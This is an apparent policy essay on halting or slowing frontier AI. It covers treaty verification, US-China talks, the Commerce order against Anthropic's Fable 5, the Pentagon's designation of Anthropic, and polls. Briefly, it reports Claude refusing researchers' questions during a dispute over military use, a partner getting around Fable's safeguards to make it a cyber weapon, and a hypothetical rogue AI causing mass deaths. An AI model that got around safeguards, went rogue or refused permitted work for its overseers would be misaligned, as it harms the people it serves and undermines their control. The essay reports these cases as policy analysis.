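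### Whether inspectors could detect cheating

In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, one of the drafters takes the American and Soviet START treaties on nuclear arms as a model, because each country could check what the other was doing. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that simple methods of checking would be enough, because hiding a training run from inspectors working in laboratories and data centers would be like taking off from an airport without the control tower noticing. This is convincing for sites that inspectors know about, but it is much harder to show that there are no others.

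*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) draws a warning from the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so a complete ban required visits to suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much doubt it could accept, not by scientific calculation. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspections.

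Daley argues that giving a rival enough access to reassure it also reveals secrets. He thinks AI makes this problem worse, because attempts to solve one part aggravate another. Better software for analyzing computer records would help inspectors catch cheating, but would also let them infer more about a country's research. The country would respond by restricting access, and domestic opponents of the agreement could use the remaining doubt to demand more inspections. The MIRI draft has this difficulty with military data centers. It allows foreign inspectors fewer visits to sensitive sites, but rivals would suspect those sites most.

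Daley discusses a much weaker agreement, in which the United States and China would report large training runs and continue developing AI. He thinks even that would appeal to them only if neither expected a short lead to become permanent dominance. Leaders would have no reason to cheat on a halt if they were certain that superintelligence would kill everyone, but they could still be tempted if they thought it might instead bring them a lasting victory.

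The draft also has a flaw in its rules for surprise inspections. A country would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year, but only if the Executive Council agreed unanimously. The United States and China both sit on the council, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this article, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Blocking an inspection would look suspicious, and countries would still have their own spies and satellites, as well as whistleblowers, to whom the draft offers asylum. But the veto is a strange feature in an agreement between governments that do not trust each other, and it would be easy to change.

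Dodge and Hochberg (2026) think no rules would help, because China wants arms control for AI so that it can cheat. They argue that American companies would obey a treaty because courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own side did not. They compare this with Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles.

The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale after signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but that treaty had no inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under a 1987 treaty that included inspections. This history is a good argument against relying on promises, but it does not show that inspections would fail. AI training would, however, be harder to inspect than missiles.

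### What negotiators and governments expect

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the American government in 2024. They recently interviewed leading arms-control negotiators and published the results as "Arms control negotiators think there won't be a U.S.-China AI treaty". Jeremie Harris told the podcaster Liron Shapira that a treaty is a "non-starter" because it would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. He also said the technology to verify a Chinese halt with confidence does not exist yet.

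The brothers expect a disaster to bring the two presidents together instead. Jeremie Harris imagines a rogue AI that leaves 93 million people without power for a month and causes two million deaths, after which Donald Trump negotiates directly with Xi Jinping. They want the United States to prepare its means of enforcement before such a disaster.

A president can make such a deal without the Senate, as Barack Obama did with Iran in 2015, but the next president can abandon it, as Donald Trump did in 2018, so it is a weak basis for a halt lasting decades. Waiting for a disaster also works only if people survive the first one. The advice to prepare is still sound, because negotiators in an emergency could use only the inspection methods that already existed.

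Official talks have barely begun. When Geopolitechs published *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* in 2026, the American and Chinese governments had held only one meeting devoted to AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The subject came up again after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. The Center for American Progress urged the two countries to use their September 2026 summit to gain time for work on controlling AI. Axios reported that after the summit the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with another exchange due by November. Neither government announced a limit on training.

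Policy experts mostly expect or want something far short of a halt. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that the process will take at least one to two years and will not end in a single arms-control treaty. It notes that at least eight Chinese bodies have a stake in the subject, but none has clear authority to evaluate the risks of the most advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) sees benefits in sharing tests and safeguards, and points out that China has years of experience registering and testing AI models.

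R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* favors talks and voluntary norms but opposes any binding commitment, because one might restrain the United States while China carried on. It notes that the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow was useful for crisis communication and was not meant to produce treaties. This is true, but the two governments agreed on the hotline in June 1963 and on the partial test ban less than two months later. Modest cooperation therefore does not rule out a larger agreement, though it rarely leads to one so quickly.

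### Slowing down by choice

Some people in the industry want to slow down without waiting for a treaty. In a September 2026 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

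These proposals differ from the MIRI draft in both what they would stop and who decides. Amodei wants progress to continue at a safer pace, while Scher and colleagues would make it illegal for anyone to train another model as large as those of 2025. A company that slows down voluntarily bears most of the burden itself and can change its mind. It does not need to inspect anybody else's computers or restrict what university researchers publish, so there is little danger of abuse. But it also provides little protection, because a competitor can ignore the effort.

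*America First*, an essay prompted by the letter "Pacing the Frontier", asks whether the United States could slow down by itself, since no other country can produce a model at the frontier. If the lead over China is about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, American companies could together delay their work by about that long before a Chinese company caught up. A national moratorium could make all of them comply, but the same limit would apply. Six months might be enough to test a model properly or fix a security problem, but it would not be enough for the decades of research that MIRI thinks necessary.

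### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions. Researchers would need a record of several years of solving problems in controlling AI, and would have to agree that their methods would work for superintelligence. Governments would need strong safeguards against misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to build superintelligence. World leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and the concentration of power first.

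The draft's fifteen articles include none of these conditions and give the agreement unlimited duration. Members would hold a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could amend the text, and only by consensus. Either the United States or China could therefore keep the halt in place for as long as it wanted, even if everyone else thought it was safe to stop.

This makes a permanent halt a real possibility. Officials who approved a dangerous system would get the blame for a catastrophe, but nobody could identify the patients who died because an AI had not discovered a cure, so officials would have good reason to keep asking for more evidence. Scher and colleagues reply that an agreement built for a long halt still lets leaders choose a shorter one, but that is true only if both governments choose it. One defender of the draft argues that a future governing body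 will know more than anyone does today and should make the decision. This is a good reason to leave the technical tests open, but not to let a single government prolong the halt indefinitely.

The agreement could instead expire after, say, ten years unless both governments renewed it. But a quarrel over trade or Taiwan might then prevent renewal, and both countries would go back to racing. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will prefer the risk of a halt that lasts too long. People who think the danger is small, or who expect AI to save many lives, have more reason to want an expiry date.

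Scher and colleagues also accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers. They answer that without a halt, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, a far greater concentration of power. The comparison holds only if somebody soon builds a superintelligence and manages to control it. If superintelligence is decades away, the halt would create the monitoring powers long before they were needed.

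The halt might also end in failure. The drafters admit that a country outside the agreement, or a secret project inside it, could lead the other members to abandon the agreement and build a superintelligence themselves. Because factories would have kept producing chips during the halt, the new race could begin with much larger training runs than were possible before. A cap on chip production would reduce this danger, but the draft permits the council to impose one without requiring it.

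## Emergency powers over AI inside one country

A government can act against a company on its own territory within hours, while a worldwide treaty would take years to negotiate. On 12 June 2026 the United States Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, and within hours the company switched off its two most capable models for every customer in the world. Commerce relied on export law because Congress had passed no law on when the government may halt AI work, though advocates had been proposing one since 2024.

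### Early proposals for a power to stop AI

*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) is a plan that Gladstone AI, the Harris brothers' firm, wrote for the State Department, which did not endorse it. According to VentureBeat, the firm began work in October 2022 and spoke with more than 200 people, including AI executives and national security officials.

As Claims Journal (2024) describes the plan, the government would start with interim safeguards, such as export controls on the supply chain for advanced AI, and use the time gained to build its own expertise. Congress would then create a regulatory agency, and the rules would later extend to other countries. At the legislative stage, Harris and colleagues want Congress to define emergency powers for fast-moving AI incidents that could do irreversible harm to national security, alongside licensing and civil and criminal liability.

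If an AI incident could quickly do irreversible harm, there is good reason to let officials act before a court or legislature can. But officials would have to predict that harm, and the less evidence the law required for the prediction, the more broadly they could use the power.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted a model bill, the *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), that combined emergency powers with permits, hardware monitoring, new liability rules and a dedicated government office. Neil Chilson, a critic of the bill, said the emergency powers would last six months. The group's director, Green-Lowe, replied in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that they would lapse after two months without presidential approval.

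Under that rule, an official could start an emergency before the president agreed, but could not keep it going alone. This is reasonable protection against an overzealous regulator, but much weaker protection against a president who wants the emergency to continue. The Center for AI Policy's next model bill, published in April 2025, focused on testing requirements for advanced systems.

### The Sanders moratorium

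The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban building or upgrading AI data centers from the day it became law, without any official having to declare an emergency. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced it in the U.S. Senate on 25 March, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York joined him in proposing it.

The ban would cover any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also cover sites that use more than 20 megawatts and have either liquid cooling or very high power per server rack, whether or not they run AI. Twenty megawatts is enough for about 14,000 Nvidia H100 chips, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including its share of cooling. Work already under way would have to stop.

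Construction could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions:

- The government would approve AI products before release, to make sure they did not threaten workers' well-being, civil rights or "the future of humanity".
- Policies would prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public.
- New data centers would not raise electricity bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would create union jobs.
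- Communities affected by a data center could reject it.

One of these laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. Only the product approvals have much to do with extinction, although Sanders cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe people out.

The bill has no end date. A later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting any of the conditions, but it would need the president's signature or two-thirds of each house. Forty-one of the 100 senators can usually block a bill, so a minority could keep the moratorium in force even if most legislators wanted to end it.

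The export provision would reach much further, requiring the Commerce Department to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centers or other large-scale AI work to any country without comparable laws. No country, including the United States, seems to have laws that meet the whole list, so the ban would initially cover allies as well as rivals. It would make it harder for companies to move their building projects abroad, but it would also give other countries a strong reason to buy from competing chip makers or become chip makers themselves.

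The bill would let the Energy Department issue subpoenas, inspect sites and make future permits depend on compliance, but it sets no fines or prison terms. Existing data centers could keep running, so companies could continue to train models in them. The bill would be a slow response to an AI emergency because it limits only the growth of computing power.

Daly (2026) reported the bill's introduction for the Associated Press in *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*. WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) called the bill unlikely to advance in either chamber. The Senate referred it to the commerce committee, and Congress.wiki listed no further action as of the end of May. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in January 2027.

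### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Commerce Department's letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a license before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5, its new public model, or the more capable Mythos 5. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's employees. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it cut off access for everyone.

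Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce had regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but had never issued one this broad.

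In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal basis plausible. He noted that export law covers technical information as well as goods, and treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But he doubted that it covers using a model over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export law to remote use, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

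The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises a similar doubt about whether access counts as an export, since a user types a question and reads an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies might train their own models on huge numbers of those answers. Commerce had also cited a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, to justify an order that covered citizens of every foreign country.

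The government and Anthropic disagreed about the danger too. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made the model usable as a cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that revealed a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

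Outsiders had little evidence to judge between them. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that another part of the Commerce Department had assessed the risk. He also said the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, S&P Global (2026) reported. An ordinary application for an export license also goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments.

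A legal technology company sued over the order on 23 June. Export law exempts such decisions from the usual court review of government agencies, so challengers have to argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of approved organizations from the Mythos restrictions. It lifted all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) records that access returned on 1 July. Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*.

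The order's effect went beyond Anthropic. That month President Trump had set up a voluntary scheme that lets developers show the government new models up to 30 days before release. When a congressman asked what would make the next company take part, Kessler said companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal". *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

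The episode showed that the government can get a commercial model withdrawn almost immediately, but the order did not forbid Anthropic from training a more dangerous one. An American employee could have kept using Mythos 5 for that work. Export law is therefore a poor substitute for a power to stop hazardous development, even if the courts accept that it covers remote use.

### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

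Anthropic was also fighting a government order unrelated to unsafe models. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Anthropic's AI system, Claude, for "all lawful purposes". The company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which let his department bar its products from military contracts.

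Hegseth used two laws, and a difference in their wording decided much of what followed. Section 3252 of the code governing the armed forces concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or spy on a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers similar acts by "any person".

A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation in March, calling it "contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious", as Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* reports. In August the court made the block permanent, finding that the designation did not meet the law's definition and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.

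The designation under the 2018 law went to an appeals court in Washington. In April the court declined to suspend it while the case continued, although the judges thought Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

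According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was involved. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. The Department of War feared that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found that fear reasonable and held that the company did not need to have hostile intentions, though the dissenting judge thought the law required them.

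The department had skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, but the judges ruled that this did not affect the result, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). They also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public statements. The California court had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same facts.

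Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that Anthropic has challenged the appeals court's ruling. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law remains in force and the other designation is blocked.

The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in weapons and software that work when soldiers need them, and it could have protected that interest by buying from another company. It instead used a security power to press a developer to give up limits on surveillance and weapons, and made other military contractors remove the developer's products. Anyone who wants officials to have broad powers against dangerous AI has to expect them to use those powers in disputes like this one.

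### Emergencies and democratic decline

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney used data on 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that a democracy was 59 percent more likely to erode under an officially declared state of emergency (*When Democracy has a Fever*, 2019). The revised version, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), gives a figure of 75 percent.

These percentages are relative increases in risk, so they do not mean that most emergencies end in dictatorship. If a democracy normally had a 4 percent chance of starting to erode in a given year, a 59 percent increase would raise it to about 6.4 percent, and a 75 percent increase would raise it to 7 percent. The figure also changed between versions, which is another reason not to rely heavily on the exact number.

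It is hard to tell from such data how much of the decline the emergencies caused. Governments declare them during coups, insurgencies and economic crises, which can damage a democracy on their own, and a leader who already plans to seize power may declare one as a convenient first step. Lührmann and Rooney compare an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of serious illness and also make it worse.

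Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies societal collapse, uses "stomp reflex" to describe governments' tendency to respond to a crisis by taking more power and restricting people's freedom. His historical examples help explain how a crisis becomes an opportunity for rulers, but they don't show how often this happens, and people remember the abuses better than the emergencies that ended quietly.

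*Terrorism and Democratic Recession*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, considers three ways terrorism might damage democracy: emergency powers, a larger repressive state and populist politics. It tentatively concludes that the last two matter most, which is a reason to look beyond formal emergencies. The Israel Democracy Institute describes something similar in India under Narendra Modi, where numerous presidential orders added up to "undeclared rule by executive decree".

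Neither the Fable order nor the Pentagon's designation followed a declaration of emergency aimed at AI, so Lührmann and Rooney's numbers don't apply directly to them. But a country could avoid declaring emergencies and still let officials use export and procurement law in much the same way. If legislators put safeguards only on formal emergency powers, officials would find those other laws easier to use.

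### Which safeguards would help

The two rulings on Anthropic are unusually good evidence for narrow triggers, because the same facts led to opposite results under two definitions of a risk. The company was protected under the law that required an adversary, but not under the law that covered any person. Congress could allow an AI halt only after a finding that a particular system can do a specified kind of harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and that its developer has failed to prevent it. An independent body could make the technical finding. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent legal process, and its chief executive has proposed using outside assessments.

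A narrow definition may not cover a danger nobody foresaw. Congress could allow a short halt on weaker evidence and require stronger evidence to extend it. Officials could then act within hours, as Commerce did in June, without gaining a permanent power over every developer.

An expiry date is useful only if someone other than the person using the power must approve a renewal. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran every year since 1979. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but the president can veto that vote, as Trump did in 2019 when both houses tried to end his emergency on the Mexican border. Lührmann and Rooney warned at the time that his declaration put the United States among eroding democracies.

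If an AI halt instead expired after, say, 30 days unless both houses voted to continue it, the president would have to persuade them that the danger remained. A president whose party controls Congress might find that easy. Congress might also fail to vote in time because of an unrelated dispute, and a dangerous system would go back into use. Congress could reduce that risk by guaranteeing a prompt vote that a minority could not block.

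Courts can act while the legislature is still debating, but they need something to check. In the Anthropic case, the appeals court took almost seven months and then deferred to the government. American surveillance law has a better model for urgent cases. The attorney general can approve emergency wiretapping in foreign intelligence investigations but must apply to a special court within seven days. Before a company had lost months of business, a similar court for AI could see secret evidence, question technical experts and decide whether a halt met the legal definition. Its judges might become too trusting if they heard only from the government, so the developer's lawyers, or independent ones with security clearances, would have to take part.

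Judges, legislators and outside experts also need to be free to disagree with the government, a freedom that India's opposition lost during the Emergency. If a rule had to apply equally to every developer, judges could also check whether it did. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If a court could demand an explanation for that difference, officials would find it harder to use a safety power against a company they disliked.

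## Legitimacy and consent compared

The table compares the population programs with the six kinds of AI measure on five questions. The last column shows whether governments have used each measure.

| Measure | Who decides | Whom it constrains | Can they refuse? | What triggers it | How it ends | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population control in India and China | National governments | Mostly poor people in India, most couples in China | Rarely without a penalty | Forecasts of poverty and shortage | Indian voters removed the government; China dropped its rule after about 35 years | Used |
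| Worldwide surveillance | A world authority or one dominant state | Everyone | No | A technology that makes mass destruction easy, or the expectation of one | Possibly never | On paper |
| Pivotal act | One AI company | Rival developers and other owners of AI chips | No | The company's own judgment | When the company stops enforcing it | On paper |
| Airstrikes on data centers | Allied governments | States outside the halt, and people near the target | The state can comply; the neighbors have no say | Intelligence about a forbidden data center | When the halt ends | On paper |
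| Sabotage under MAIM | Each rival government | The other side's AI projects | A strong state can resist | Fear that a rival is close to dominance | When states agree on something easier to verify | On paper for AI; used against nuclear programs |
| Treaty for a worldwide halt | The United States and China, then other members | Owners of large chip clusters, and AI researchers | States can stay out but face sanctions or worse | Limits on chips and training, fixed in advance | When the Executive Council agrees unanimously | On paper |
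| Emergency powers in one country | A president or an agency | AI companies and their customers | Companies can sue | Officials' finding of danger | Depends on the law; the Fable order lasted 18 days | Used in 2026 |

Historians can count the victims of India's campaign, but estimates of the harm that most of the AI measures would do are guesswork. The closest thing to a data-center moratorium in practice is a pause on permits. New York and Texas have both stopped issuing permits for large data centers, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds*.

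### Who bears the burden

India's campaign acted on people's bodies, and a government has no reliable way to undo a sterilization, whereas it can return or pay for a chip it confiscates. The 8.1 million operations of 1976–77 affected about 1.3 percent of the population, mainly people too poor to buy their way out.

Chip limits would at first affect much richer people, the owners of expensive computing clusters. AI researchers would lose some freedom to experiment and publish, which is serious but much less so than forced surgery. A treaty would therefore be far milder in its early years than either population program, though it would affect more people as smaller computers became worth inspecting. A halt would also preserve an inequality between countries, because American and Chinese companies already have nearly all the strongest models and a country without one could not build its own.

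Universal surveillance would harm most individuals less than sterilization did, but nobody could escape it. Even if false alarms led police to wrongly arrest only one person in 100,000 each year, that would be 80,000 people worldwide.

An airstrike could do the most damage, because even a small chance of starting a war can outweigh everything else about it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strike killed 50 people at a data center and had a 1 percent chance of starting a war that killed ten million. The expected death toll would be about 100,000, almost all of them people who had nothing to do with AI. That is more than fifty times the number of deaths the Shah Commission connected with India's sterilizations.

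By comparison, the order against Fable 5 did little harm. But it cut off customers all over the world, and only Americans could vote against the government responsible.

### Agreement by the majority

Parking fines, one of Hardin's own examples, meet his standard of majority agreement fairly well because most drivers can vote. A treaty to halt AI would affect everyone on Earth, but only governments would sign it. The United States and China have about 1.75 billion people, or 21 percent of the world, so a treaty between them would fall far short of a majority even if all their people approved. Adding India, the European Union, Indonesia and Pakistan would bring the total to just over half. A government's signature is also only indirect evidence of what its people want, especially in China, where voters cannot remove the government.

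The treaty still comes closer to Hardin's standard than most of the alternatives. A company planning a pivotal act would not seek consent from anyone outside the company. Under MAIM, states accept each other's threats only in the sense that they cannot prevent them. A moratorium enacted by Congress would meet the standard for Americans, but the export ban in the Sanders bill would also affect foreigners, who do not elect Congress.

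Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, whereas a citizen who votes against a tax must still pay it. A rule can become binding custom if nearly all states follow it as law, but this usually takes years, and a state that objects from the beginning is generally exempt.

The United Nations Security Council offers a faster route, because every UN member has already agreed to carry out its decisions. In 2004 its Resolution 1540 ordered all states, including those that had never signed the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, to pass laws to keep such weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. The Council could limit AI training in the same way if Russia, Britain and France did not veto the decision. Without such a decision, treaty members could refuse to sell chips to a country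 outside the treaty but would have no clear legal right to bomb it.

In Persuasion, Miotti appeals instead to self-interest, arguing that it is in no country's interest for anyone, including itself, to develop a technology that could overpower every government. Even if that is true, a country can have an interest in something without agreeing to it. Indian officials also believed that smaller families were in poor people's interest. Yudkowsky's argument about Iceland is stronger because it concerns harm to other countries, and a state has a duty not to endanger its neighbors whether or not it signs a treaty. But a government accused of endangering the world may sincerely believe that its project is safe.

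Majority agreement is not enough to make coercion acceptable. In the early twentieth century, elected legislatures in about thirty American states passed laws to sterilize people they considered unfit, many of them patients in mental institutions. The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in 1927, and doctors sterilized more than 60,000 people under such laws. Voters could have stopped this, but most of them were in no danger of being sterilized.

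A dissenting minority therefore needs protections that a vote cannot take away. The most basic is protection from bodily harm, which counts against airstrikes as well as forced sterilization. Money would mostly be enough for chip owners. The American government already has to pay for private property it takes, and a treaty could require payment for chips that inspectors order switched off. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research, and governments could make a similar offer to AI researchers, who would lose their careers. Dissenters also need a way to reopen the question, and the MIRI draft hardly provides one.

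### Risks and benefits that nobody chose

Supporters of a halt argue that AI developers impose a risk on people who never accepted it and cannot opt out. Miotti points out that Altman has called superhuman machine intelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, yet he describes OpenAI as a superintelligence research company.

Regulators normally keep such risks very small. Britain's Health and Safety Executive holds that an industrial hazard should expose a member of the public to no more than a one in 10,000 chance of death per year. A 1 percent chance of human extinction over ten years gives everyone alive about a one in 1,000 chance of death per year, ten times that limit.

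Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, a 2000 paper on the remote possibility that a particle collider could cause a catastrophe, objects to leaving this decision to scientists the laboratory itself consults. Their standards, even if sincere, may differ from those of the public or risk experts. The objection applies even more strongly to AI companies, which choose their own standards and profit from the product. It also applies to anyone who would order an airstrike based on a personal estimate of the danger.

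Specialists disagree about how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in exchange for the benefits of leading in AI. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked 111 security practitioners, most of them current or former American officials, where they would set the limit. Thirty-five percent set it below 1 percent, 12 percent set it at 20 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to set one. Fifty-six respondents also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than ten million people by 2050, and 34 of them put it at or above their own limit. That comparison leaves out about half the sample. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

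Developers could reply that elected governments know about their work and have chosen not to stop it, and that societies accept the risks of traffic and chemical plants in the same way. This is a reasonable answer to Americans, who can vote for a different government. But a Kenyan would face the same danger without any say over American or Chinese law.

Opponents of a halt argue that it would also impose a harm without consent. Pessimists Archive claims that suffocating AI would kill people whom drugs discovered with its help could have saved. If a halt delayed by ten years a drug that would save a million lives a year, ten million people would die. That is about an eighth of 1 percent of the world's population, so a halt that lowered the chance of extinction by more than an eighth of a percentage point would, in expectation, save more lives than were lost to the delay. The patients could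 still object that they never agreed to die for a statistical benefit to everyone else.

People in poorer countries may also have more to gain from AI than people in rich ones, and they seem more enthusiastic about it. In a survey by the polling firm Public First, 74 percent of Nigerians and 65 percent of Indians supported building more AI data centers, compared with about 30 percent of British, German and French voters. Only 26 percent of Americans did, according to BizPac Review's *Americans really don't want new AI data centers, poll suggests* (2026). Supporting data centers does not necessarily mean accepting a risk of extinction. A Pew Research Center survey (2026) found that Americans expect AI to widen the gap between rich and poor countries. If they are right, poorer countries would lose less from a halt, but Nigerians may reasonably want to judge that for themselves.

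The MIRI draft's exceptions for existing AI and for medicine reduce the harm but do not remove it. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. An AI treaty could similarly compensate poorer countries by guaranteeing them cheap access to existing models and monitored computing power.

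Neither supporters nor opponents of a halt can get everybody's consent. A dying patient can agree to take a dangerous experimental drug because the risk is the patient's own, but cannot accept a risk of extinction on behalf of eight billion other people. Someone who fears extinction likewise cannot give up a cure on the patient's behalf. The main difference is that future patients would still get the drug after a temporary halt, while nobody would recover from extinction. That favors a halt with medical exceptions and a fixed date for review, but the longer the halt lasts, the more patients will die because of it.

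### What the polls asked

*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research group NORC. In the poll, 64 percent said AI was developing "too fast", 27 percent "about right" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In an earlier survey, the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 percent said "too quickly". Pew also recorded people who were not sure, who made up 16 percent. The difference in wording seems to have had little effect on the main result.

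The Future of Life Institute (2025) reported that, on a different question, again 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until someone had proved it safe, while 5 percent supported the present fast, unregulated development. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports that the firm surveyed 2,000 adults online, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Later that month, the institute published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The survey is better evidence of public opinion because signatories choose themselves. But the survey's condition was easy to accept, since respondents did not have to say who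 would judge the proof or what to do about a country that refused to wait.

Few people want to stop AI completely. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in September, found that Americans wanted to slow AI down, but most also thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. It is hard to do both unless China slows down too. A treaty could resolve this, but people who told a pollster that AI was moving too fast were not endorsing one.

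Opposition to data centers is similarly hard to interpret. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reports that 49 percent of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16 percent opposed it. Many critics of data centers worry about electricity, water and the environment, so they may want the moratorium even if they think AI is safe.

Few polls come close to asking about extraordinary methods, and those that do find much less support for them. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), a survey of 1,976 adults, 45 percent opposed using emergency laws to force AI companies to comply with the government and 35 percent supported it. The survey took place during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, so respondents were probably thinking about military demands. They might be more willing to support using such laws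 against a dangerous model.

Rocco's *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* reports that 76 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government monitoring of Americans. If this poll and the AP-NORC poll describe the same population, at least 40 percent of Americans (64 + 76 − 100) both think AI is moving too fast and fear that kind of monitoring, which would be more than six in ten of those who say "too fast". Supporters of mass surveillance therefore cannot assume that people who think AI is moving too fast will agree with them.

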